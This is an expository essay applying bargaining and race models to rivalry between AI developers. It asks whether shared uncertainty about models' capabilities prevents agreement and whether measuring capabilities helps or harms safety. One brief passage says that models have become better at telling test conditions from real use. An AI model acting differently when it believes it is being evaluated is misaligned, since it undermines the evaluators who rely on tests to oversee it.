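# Uncertainty about AI capabilities that the developers themselves share

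## Hidden strength and unknown strength

Bargaining theory studies how rivals divide something they both want, and why they sometimes fight over it when a settlement would have left both better off. Political scientists developed much of the theory to explain wars. In the standard account, each side knows its own strength but cannot convince the other of it, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Some writers now apply the theory to the companies and states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the standard account fits less well there because AI developers do not fully know their own strength. A developer often cannot predict what its next model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) will be able to do, and it cannot establish everything that a finished model can do.

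### Fearon's bargaining model

The standard account owes most to the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he starts from a puzzle. War destroys lives and resources, so whatever outcome a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. A theory of war between rational states has to explain what stopped them from agreeing.

In the model, two sides, A and B, divide a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also harms them by cA and cB, measured in the same units as the good, so A can expect p − cA from a fight and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Suppose a settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. A prefers this to fighting if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore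 prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting harms either side, however lopsided the odds.

Fearon illustrates this with two people who bargain over $100. They can fight, at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. If each feels certain of winning, however, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its chance at r, no split satisfies both when their combined overconfidence, p + r − 1, exceeds their combined cost of fighting, cA + cB.

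The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that the sides do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the good finely enough. For AI rivals, the good might be influence over how the world uses the technology, and the fight might be a war, a campaign of sabotage or an unrestrained race.

Given that the range exists, Fearon finds two main reasons why rational sides may still miss it. (He allows for a third, a good that nobody can divide, but finds it less convincing, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another.)

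One reason is private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength and the other does not. Fearon also counts resolve, the willingness to bear the costs of a fight. If A knew B's costs, it would demand exactly p + cB, the most that B would concede. If A does not know them, a larger demand gets A more when B concedes but makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proves that under broad conditions, when A's own costs are small, A's best demand carries some risk of war. A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because B would give whatever answer led to the smallest demand, whether or not it meant to fight. To be believed, B has to do something that a less resolute B would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can themselves cause war.

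Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It could not simply announce its strength, because the Russians had no reason to believe the claim, and revealing its war plan would have made winning harder.

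The other reason is the commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side will later have reason to break it and both know this. Suppose A would win a fight today with probability p1 but from the next period on with a higher probability p2. Once stronger, A will demand a larger share, and no promise it makes today can prevent this. B may then prefer to fight now. In Fearon's version, B does so when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where cB is B's losses from fighting and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, B attacks when it expects to lose a lot of strength and cB is small. It does so even though neither side lacks information about p1, p2 or the other's motives.

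*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes both mechanisms in a model of AI rivalry. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that State B could no longer resist. A knows whether it would abuse that advantage, but B does not. B sees how costly a signal of restraint A has sent, then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. A hides its intention, but the advantage arrives on schedule, and both states know that the technology will work.

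### What Fearon says about misjudged strength

Fearon does discuss sides that misjudge their own strength. He notes a popular explanation of war, that leaders "may rationally overestimate" their chance of victory. He considers it incomplete and names three possible sources of conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias leaders, for instance when they believe their own nationalist rhetoric. The world is complex, so analysts in different states may disagree about what a new technology or tactic will do in battle. Finally, one side may have private information.

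Fearon counts only private information as a rationalist explanation for disagreement about relative power. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it. Fearon attributes disagreement that comes from complexity to bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to reason through a hard problem. He calls this "entirely plausible" but leaves it outside his theory. In his conclusion, he grants that it may turn out to be the more important cause of such disagreements. If private information about capabilities mattered much, leaders facing a firm opponent should sometimes conclude that they were weaker than they had thought, and he knew of no crisis in which that had clearly happened.

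In Fearon's article, a rational side can misjudge its chances because it lacks facts about the other side, and a less than rational side can misjudge them by reasoning badly. He does not consider a state that lacks facts about its own forces. His closest example is the Japanese army of 1904, which was relatively untested, but he says Japan's leaders knew it much better than the Russians did. He writes that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information" but must be whatever prevents the side that has the information from disclosing it. His remedy in principle is for the sides to pool what they know, which assumes that at least one of them has the relevant information.

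Later work has mostly kept this assumption. In *Paradigm Shift*, a short account of the current state of the theory, Lake and Wan (2025) consider it likely that states always have private information about their own capabilities. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a survey article, treats "uncertainty" and "asymmetric information" as synonyms. By contrast, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) object in *Learning When to Fight* that the usual models take the gap in information as given, whereas states often have to find out how strong they are. They note that one purpose of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, one side starts out ignorant of its own strength and can spend resources to learn it in secret. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) similarly varies how accurately each side can judge what it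 has to gain, though the information stays private there too.

### Who knows what

It helps to separate three situations that the word "uncertainty" tends to run together.

Sometimes only one side knows how capable a model is. When a company has trained and tested a model but not released it, its competitors do not have the scores. This is private information in Fearon's sense, and AI companies have plenty of it. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, needed special access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished facts about how the companies use them.

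Uncertainty is shared when neither side knows a relevant fact, including a fact about its own strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A competitor who stole all of a developer's documents would have found that the developer was unsure too.

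Developers and outside reviewers sometimes form different opinions from the same evidence. Anthropic argued in a risk report of February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using unpublished material from the company and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is an imperfect example, because Anthropic may have held evidence that METR never saw, and METR could doubt the argument without believing its conclusion was false. But such differences can arise even over a single table of results. In a note on its own measurements, METR (2026) warned that as models come to solve most of its test tasks, the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis.

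People usually describe differing opinions in terms of priors, the probabilities a party starts from before it sees evidence. Parties that start from the same probabilities have a common prior, and if they see the same evidence and reason correctly, they reach the same estimate. Harsanyi's position is that parties have a common prior, and most bargaining models assume this. If the priors differ, two parties can read the same test report, reason correctly, and still disagree.

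Real cases combine hidden and unknown strength. A developer may keep a test score secret without knowing how far it falls short of what the model could do. A rival who obtained the score would learn what the developer had hidden, but both would still be uncertain about what the model could do.

### What a developer may not know

A developer may not know how capable its next model will be, how capable its current model is, or how useful the model's abilities would be against a rival.

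Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's overall performance and the data and computing power that its developer chooses before training. These laws do not show which tasks the model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues judge new capabilities hard to predict, even for developers, and consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. In Fearon's terms, the developer does not know its own p2, whereas his account of the commitment problem assumes that both sides know it.

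Once the model exists, the developer can run capability evaluations, in which testers give it tasks, for example in programming or biology, and score the results. The scores are only a partial guide to what the model can do, because test conditions differ from real use and models have become better at telling the two apart.

The score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that will give it tools and run it step by step, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the actual test, with six attempts at each task. The difference between what a test drew out of a model and what the model could have done, called the elicitation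 gap, can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain multi-step tasks in which better elicitation changed the results much more than moving from one model version to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that the worst harmful behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound.

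"What this model can do" may not even refer to a single fact. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates further training that makes existing behaviour more reliable from training that gives the model abilities it could not reach before. Where the line falls depends on how many attempts and how much optimisation one allows, so two rivals who want to agree on a model's capabilities would first have to agree on those limits.

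*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, now a common summary of a model's ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The figure also applies mainly to tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates the uncertainty with METR's estimate for Claude Opus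 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, which was about 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Even with perfect tests, the developer would not know how much an ability is worth against a rival. This is what counts in Fearon's model, because p is the chance of winning and depends on both sides. A company may know exactly how well its model finds software flaws but have no idea whether the other side has already fixed them. The problem is older than AI. Fifteenth-century rulers could count their cannon without knowing how useful they would be, because, as Gibilisco and colleagues mention, artillery's effectiveness in war was at first uncertain.

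### Two meanings of verification

Verification is any procedure that gives one party evidence about another's conduct or capabilities without relying on the other's word. An inspector who reads a company's internal test results learns something the company already knows. Verification can also uncover something nobody knew, as when testers measure an ability for the first time, and the result may surprise the developer as much as its rival.

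By Fearon's argument, the inspector's work can help because rivals will believe an inspector when they would not believe each other's announcements. That reason does not apply to the testers' work, because the developer has nothing to conceal or bluff about until the result comes in. A new measurement might give both sides a common figure to bargain over, but one of them might also learn from it that it is far ahead. Fearon's model therefore does not settle whether verification helps rivals reach agreement when no party holds the missing facts.

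## The view that shared uncertainty does not prevent agreement

On this view, rivals that do not know their own strength are not hiding it from each other. Both work from the same odds, so they can calculate a settlement that each prefers to fighting, much as two people can agree on how to split a lottery prize before the draw. Verification addresses the problem of one side knowing something the other does not, so it is unnecessary when both share the same uncertainty.

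Writers on AI rivalry often assume that shared uncertainty prevents agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, warns that greater uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities makes war more likely, because the sides can no longer negotiate from common knowledge of their relative strength. Someone who thinks agreement is still possible would reply that this argument fails to distinguish what one side hides from what neither side knows.

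### A worked example

Suppose A has built a new AI system that would help it in a conflict with B. A would win with probability 0.7 if the system is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and the two cases are equally likely. The good in dispute is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and both sides care only about what they get on average.

If neither side knows whether the system is strong, both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. Each side expects 0.4 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. This range is as wide as it would be if both sides knew the system's strength, because in Fearon's model the width depends only on the costs of fighting.

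Now suppose that A tests the system in secret. A strong A expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak A expects 0.2, and B has to make a final offer without knowing which it faces. If B offers 0.6, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.2, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.8, but a strong A fights and B gets only 0.2. The low offer is worth 0.5 to B on average, so B makes it, and war comes half the time. B takes this risk knowingly, because a weak A would settle for so little, so the war does not result from a miscalculation.

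A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its result, since a weak A would announce the same thing. But if an inspector shows the result to both sides, a deal is possible again, at 0.6 to 0.8 for a strong A or 0.2 to 0.4 for a weak one. The table compares the three cases, assuming that B makes a final offer and that A accepts unless it would do better by fighting.

| Who knows A's strength | B's offer to A | Chance of war | A's average | B's average |
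|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only A | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 if strong, 0.2 if weak | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Verification prevents a war with an average loss of 0.1 when only A knows. If nobody knows, there is no war to prevent, and a test that both sides watched would not change either side's average payoff. The example treats each side's knowledge as fixed, so it does not cover rivals who can pay to learn their strength.

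### Why both sides cannot expect to gain

Most rivals also have some private information, which might lead each to rate its own chances so highly that no settlement satisfies both. This is the mutual optimism explanation of war, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey made famous. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) proves that this explanation cannot be right under certain assumptions.

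The argument starts with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Judging by her own die alone, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and a 4 for Alice can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can also at best tie. That leaves only a 6, which can at best tie with another 6. Since a tie still costs the fee, neither ever plays.

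The theorem extends this reasoning to private information about the chance of winning, the costs of war or the likely result of negotiations. It assumes that war is costly, and that the two sides have a common prior and reason correctly from what they learn. It also assumes that war is common knowledge when it happens, meaning that both sides know of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. The last assumption is that either side can secure a negotiated settlement whatever the other does, on terms that do not depend on which side chose it. Under these assumptions, no equilibrium contains a war.

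The proof is short. Take all the situations in which war would occur. Whatever A knows in each, it must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling. Averaged over all of them, then, A's chance of winning must be at least its share in the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The same goes for B. Now add the two conditions together. The chances of winning sum to 1, and so do the shares, which gives

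1 ≥ 1 + (average cost to A) + (average cost to B).

Because war causes losses, two sides cannot both expect to gain from it once each considers what the other's willingness to fight reveals.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had used the same kind of averaging to prove that if two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. In his example, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, each can infer less from the other's figure, but the theorem implies that they will keep exchanging revised estimates until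 they agree.

Rivals are unlikely to trade honest estimates in this way, but Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires only that the decision to fight be common knowledge. The theorem also holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as a leader's habit of ignoring bad news, though it can fail if the rivals' priors differ enough.

If rivals have a common prior and no private information, their estimated chances of winning already sum to 1, so the theorem adds little. The theorem matters to the view because it also seems to cover rivals who have a little private information about themselves.

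### Can one side impose peace?

In the worked example, though, war occurs half the time when only A knows its strength, even though the two sides have a common prior. The theorem does not apply there because B's offer is final. Once A refuses 0.2, B knows that A is strong and would rather offer 0.6 than fight, but the rules do not allow a second offer. Fey and Ramsay have in mind countries with a hot line. If both knew they were about to fight, at least one would want to call the other with a proposal the other would accept.

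Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the theorem assumes each side can impose a settlement on the other, a power that no state has. Suppose both sides know that A is strong, and the available settlement is an even split. A would get 0.6 from fighting, so it prefers to fight. B would get 0.2, so it prefers to settle. Under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions, B can choose the settlement and A must accept 0.5. Peace here does not depend on what the sides infer from each other, since neither is hiding anything. Slantchev and Tarar also analyse a hot line on which the side that likes the status quo can answer every refusal with another offer. That side never concedes anything, a result they call "substantively silly".

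They therefore defend the usual model, in which a refused offer can lead to war. The uninformed side makes the low offer when it puts the probability that its opponent is strong below

(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB),

where pS and pW are the opponent's chances of winning when strong and when weak. In the worked example this comes to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. B puts the probability at only 1/2, so it takes the gamble. (If fighting cost each side more than 0.2, B would pay for peace instead.) Slantchev and Tarar call the uninformed side optimistic when it is below the threshold and the informed side optimistic when it is strong. War then occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

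The uninformed side can also remain optimistic after the other side refuses an offer. Slantchev and Tarar give a case in which the opponent's chance of winning may be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting again. If the middle value has probability 1/3 and the highest has probability less than 0.4, the uninformed side opens with an offer that only the weakest opponent would accept. If it could make another offer after a refusal, that offer would still be too low for the strongest opponent to accept.

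They also doubt that results about bets carry over to crises. A player with a good roll wants to look weak so that the other player will bet, while a player with a bad roll doesn't want to play. Agreeing to play is therefore a reliable sign of strength. In a crisis, both strong and weak sides want to look strong to get better terms, so a show of readiness to fight reveals little unless it carries a real risk of war.

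Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer with models in which either side can start a war. They object that Slantchev and Tarar apply a different test of optimism to each side, and that a model in which only one side has private information cannot be about mutual optimism. But in their own results, one side's optimism is enough to create a risk of war. The risk exists if one country might have information that would lead it to prefer war to a fixed peaceful settlement.

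*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, an earlier paper by Fey and Ramsay (2010), considers every bargaining procedure in which either side can veto an agreement at any stage. When both sides have private information about their strength and the costs of fighting are low, none of these procedures rules out war. When the private information is instead about those costs, some procedures can keep the peace.

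The worked example shows that the difficulty arises even when only one side is informed. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give A the same share whether it was strong or weak, because otherwise a weak A would imitate a strong one. A strong A needs at least 0.6. B expects 0.4 from fighting on average, so it will not give up more than 0.6. Only a share of exactly 0.6 satisfies both, and if fighting were any less damaging to either side, no share would.

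Slantchev and Tarar make the stronger case as far as AI is concerned. A state or company cannot make a determined rival keep negotiating, so the 2007 theorem offers little reassurance when developers know something about themselves that others do not. The view is still defensible in a narrower form, for facts unknown to both sides, and neither pair of authors traces a war to such a fact.

### Settling early

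The argument so far assumes that both sides care only about their average share. If they also dislike risk, they have another reason to settle before either learns A's strength. Suppose they wait until both have learned it and then split the good in the middle of the bargaining range. A gets 0.7 or 0.3, depending on its strength, and B gets the rest. If they settle beforehand on an even split, each gets 0.5 for certain. The average is the same, but a risk-averse side prefers the certain share.

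How strongly a side prefers an early deal depends on the stakes. If a side's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, an even chance of a 0.7 or 0.3 share is worth as much to it as a certain share of 0.48. If the two possible shares were 0.9 and 0.1, the gamble would be worth only 0.40. The early deal works as insurance, so the parties have to agree to it before they know the outcome.

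### When the facts come out

This insurance is hard to keep because, once both sides know A's strength, an even split lies outside the bargaining range. A strong A will not accept less than 0.6, and B will not leave a weak A with more than 0.4. One side will therefore want to reopen the deal and would rather fight than honour it.

A fixed share holds under both outcomes only if it is at least pS − cA and at most pW + cB, so the two sides' combined losses from fighting must be at least pS − pW. In the example, the losses sum to 0.2 and pS − pW is 0.4. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, an even split would just hold. Rivals can therefore make a lasting deal while uncertain about modest differences in capability, or about larger ones if conflict would be ruinous.

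Reopening the deal need not lead to war. If both sides learn the truth, they can move to a new deal that both prefer to war. In Fearon's commitment problem, B has a reason to attack early because it knows that A will grow stronger. Here, the prospect of reopening the deal gives neither side such a reason, because good and bad news are equally likely and neither side expects to lose ground on average.

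The rivals could also make the first deal depend on what they later learn about A's system. They might agree that A will get 0.6 if the system proves strong and 0.4 if it proves weak. Both shares are just inside the relevant ranges, so neither side gains by fighting, and no other deal that holds in both cases offers as much insurance. But if only A could tell which case had arisen, it would always report that its system was strong. The rivals therefore need verification to carry out the deal, even though they did not need it to sign.

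States often prepare for such news by limiting how long their agreements last. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that do not know how an agreement's gains will be divided but learn this through experience. The more uncertain they are, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate it. Noise discourages renegotiation because the parties learn little from outcomes that vary for unrelated reasons. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tests a related model on a random sample of international agreements. States use fixed terms more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are burdensome.

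These findings show that shared uncertainty is common when countries make treaties. They are weaker evidence that the uncertainty does no harm, because a sample of signed agreements leaves out the negotiations that failed. Short-term agreements also help little when the first one requires something irreversible. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back when the agreement is renegotiated.

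Rivals who expect their terms to be revised later can allow for this in their first agreement. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two rounds of bargaining in which the side making offers can raise its demands after learning that its opponent is weak. The opponent anticipates this and asks for more in the first round. Debs concludes that the inability to promise fixed terms is not a compelling explanation for war. In his model, one side knows something the other doesn't, but the same reasoning should help rivals who share the same uncertainty and are both waiting to learn more.

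### Knowing that the other side does not know

In the example, B offers 0.4 and A accepts when nobody knows A's strength. This assumes B knows that A doesn't know its own strength. Suppose instead that A has not tested its strength, but B thinks there is a probability s that A has secretly done so. An untested A or a weak one would accept an offer of 0.4, and only a strong one would fight, so this offer gives B an average payoff of 0.6 − 0.2s. Only a weak A would accept an offer of 0.2, which gives B an average of 0.4 + 0.1s. If s is greater than 2/3, B does better with the lower offer. The untested A expects 0.4 from fighting, so it refuses, and the two go to war even though neither knows more than the other about A's strength.

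A could tell B that it has run no test, but a weak A that had run one would say the same, since it would rather have 0.4 than 0.2. The problem of private information therefore returns, but now the hidden fact is what A knows. AI rivals would find it hard to reassure each other on this point. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help a state estimate the size of a rival's data centres but do not show what is running inside. Verification might therefore be useful even under shared uncertainty, to confirm that nobody has secretly run a test, although it is hard to prove that a test never took place.

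It may not be enough for each side to know that the other is ignorant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that no one else knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Aumann shows that this difference matters for agreement. He describes two people with a common prior who assign probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 to the same event. Each knows the other's probability, but neither has reason to revise, because the person at 1/3 thinks the other may not know that figure.

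Chadefaux, in *What the Enemy Knows*, studies common knowledge as a condition for peace. Repeated dealings may not make up for a lack of common knowledge. In a two-period extension of the model with infinitely many possible types of one side, Chadefaux proves that no equilibrium is peaceful if both sides must act in their own interest at every stage.

In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2011) ask when two parties can have common knowledge that they give an event the same probability. If that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, it must also be common knowledge that neither party can tell whether the event has occurred. In the worked example, the rivals can openly rely on even odds only if it is common knowledge that neither has learned the truth.

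Even that is not always enough. Lehrer and Samet describe two firms that each know only their own profit, which can be any whole number, positive or negative. Neither can ever tell which firm earned more, and this is common knowledge. Yet if they have a common prior, they can never have common knowledge that they assign the same probability to the second firm having earned more, unless that probability is 0 or 1. The same would hold for two AI developers that each know only their own test score, if scores replaced profits in the example. Neither may be able to tell who is ahead, but they still could not bargain from a probability they openly agree on.

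## The view that measuring capabilities can do harm

If shared uncertainty does not stop rivals from agreeing, they may gain nothing from measuring their capabilities. In several models from economics and political science, even a free and accurate measurement can leave all the rivals worse off, because they do best while none of them knows how strong it is.

Free information can harm parties who interact, although it cannot harm someone who acts alone and can always ignore it. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) explain why in *Learning and international environmental agreements*. Each party changes its behaviour in response to what it learns, the others respond to that change, and the result can be bad for everyone. A single party cannot prevent this by ignoring the information, because the others will still act on it.

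### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams do not bargain with each other. Each team decides only how careful to be, and being more careful slows that team down.

Each team has a capability x, which is its ability to build the technology. x is random, with all values between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, and the team with the best performance wins and uses its system. The system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to a loser, where η, also between 0 and 1, measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at η = 1 a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

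Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. In their version, a team whose performance is better by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead guarantees victory, and the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

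Both papers compare three kinds of race: one in which no team knows any capability, including its own, one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which every team knows them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that for two states, whatever the value of m, the race is never safer when each state knows only its own capability than when neither knows any, and knowing it usually makes the race more dangerous.

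### The race with numbers

The size of the effect is easiest to see at full decisiveness, where the best performer always wins. One example has two teams, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main illustration.

Suppose neither team knows its capability. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − η)s, or ηs, so the team gains εηs/μ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which loses it ε/2. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the loss. This gives

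s = μ/2η = 1.44/1.8 = 0.8,

so the risk of disaster is 20%.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the other's. Its safety level can then depend on x. The more capable team wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. If that team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals whose capability is higher than its own by up to ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The gain is εηs/(μ(1 − s′)) and the loss is εx/μ. Setting them equal gives ηs = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

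s = x/(1 + η).

The winner is the better of two random draws, so its capability averages two-thirds of μ, or 0.96. Its safety averages 0.96/1.9, or about 0.505, and the risk of disaster is about 49%. Both results match the general formulas in the two papers.

Weak teams cut safety the most, and a team with a capability of 0.38 chooses a safety level of just 0.2. But even the strongest possible team chooses 0.76, which is less than the 0.8 that every team chooses in ignorance. Strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer, which bunches the teams' performances together. Performances now fall between 0 and 0.68, whereas in ignorance they are spread over a range of 1.44. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes about twice as many possible rivals.

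If every capability is public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the other team gains nothing by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.45, for example, the leader chooses 0.5. To overtake, the laggard would have to lower its own safety to 0.05, which would make winning worth 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount, 0.1 × 0.5. The leader's safety rises from almost none when its lead is near zero to full safety when its lead is 0.9. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 49%, which matches the result with private knowledge only by a coincidence of these values.

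The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams and to five.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 20% | 68% |
| Only its own | 49% | 74% |
| Everyone's | 49% | 73% |

Ignorance is still the safest condition with five teams, but by a much smaller margin. It also offers less protection if a losing team's work can cause a disaster too, because each team then bears less of the danger it creates. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. If the weights are equal, two ignorant teams choose a safety level of only 0.44, and the risk of disaster is 56%.

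### When publishing capabilities helps

In this model, the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how close the teams are. Teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, since the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken. But if they discover they are close, they cut safety drastically.

Which effect is larger depends on m. In the illustration, private knowledge is the riskiest condition when m is below 6, and public knowledge is the riskiest when m is above 6. When capabilities are public, closely matched teams take great risks if m is high, because a tiny lead decides the race. As m falls, luck matters more and a tiny lead helps little, so these teams quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the risk comes from teams that know they are weak and take risks to catch up, and they respond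 less to a fall in m. At very low m, cutting corners hardly improves a team's chances, so every team chooses full safety whatever it knows.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States began a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Publishing the real numbers might have slowed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, by contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months.

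Both cases concern what one state knew about the other, so they provide little evidence about states that do not know their own ability. The early work on the atomic bomb is a closer example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was racing to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. It also fits the idea that ignorance restrains competitors, but the United States had entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

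Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high in established ones, where effort translates more predictably into results. Their model therefore supports publishing capabilities at some stages of AI development and keeping them private at others, but it can't be used to tell which stage AI has reached.

### The temptation to look

Even if both teams are better off ignorant, each has a reason to find out its own capability. With the numbers above, a working system is worth 1 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser. An ignorant team wins half the time, so a working system is worth 0.55 to it on average. The system has a 0.8 chance of working, so the team's average payoff is 0.44.

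Suppose one team secretly learns its capability while the other keeps choosing 0.8. The informed team can take less care when it is weak and more when it is strong, which raises its average payoff to about 0.47. If both teams learn their capabilities, and each expects the other to have done so, the average payoff falls to 0.28. Both teams would benefit from agreeing not to learn their capabilities, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

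The same temptation arises in Gibilisco and colleagues' model of secret learning, in which two sides negotiate. B cannot see whether A has paid to learn its own strength. B makes a final offer, and A must either accept it or fight.

In one of their numerical examples, on average each side has an even chance of winning and loses 0.25 by fighting. A's strength is uncertain, so its payoff from fighting could be anything from 0 to 0.5, with all values equally likely. Extra strength helps A both by raising its chance of winning and by reducing its losses. Raising A's chance of winning lowers B's, so if A's payoff from fighting is w, B's is 0.375 − 0.5w.

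If B is sure that A has not looked at its own strength, B offers 0.25, which is what A expects from fighting on average. This offer, the usual one in such models, leaves A barely willing to accept and gives B the whole benefit of avoiding war. It also gives A the strongest reason to learn its strength, because almost anything it learned could change its decision. A would accept a very generous offer or reject a very low one whatever it learned. At 0.25, A would find half the time that fighting was worth more than the offer, by 0.125 on average, so learning is worth 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.0625. If learning costs more than this, A stays ignorant and accepts, and there is no war.

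Now suppose that learning is nearly free, so that A always looks and B knows it. If B raises its offer x slightly, it avoids war with an A whose payoff from fighting is about x, and thereby gains (1 − x) − (0.375 − 0.5x). The higher offer also goes to every weaker A that would have accepted less. Since the number of weaker cases grows in proportion to x, B's best offer satisfies

0.625 − 0.5x = x,

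which gives x = 0.417. A fights if it learns that fighting is worth more than that, which happens one time in six, so the risk of war is about 17%.

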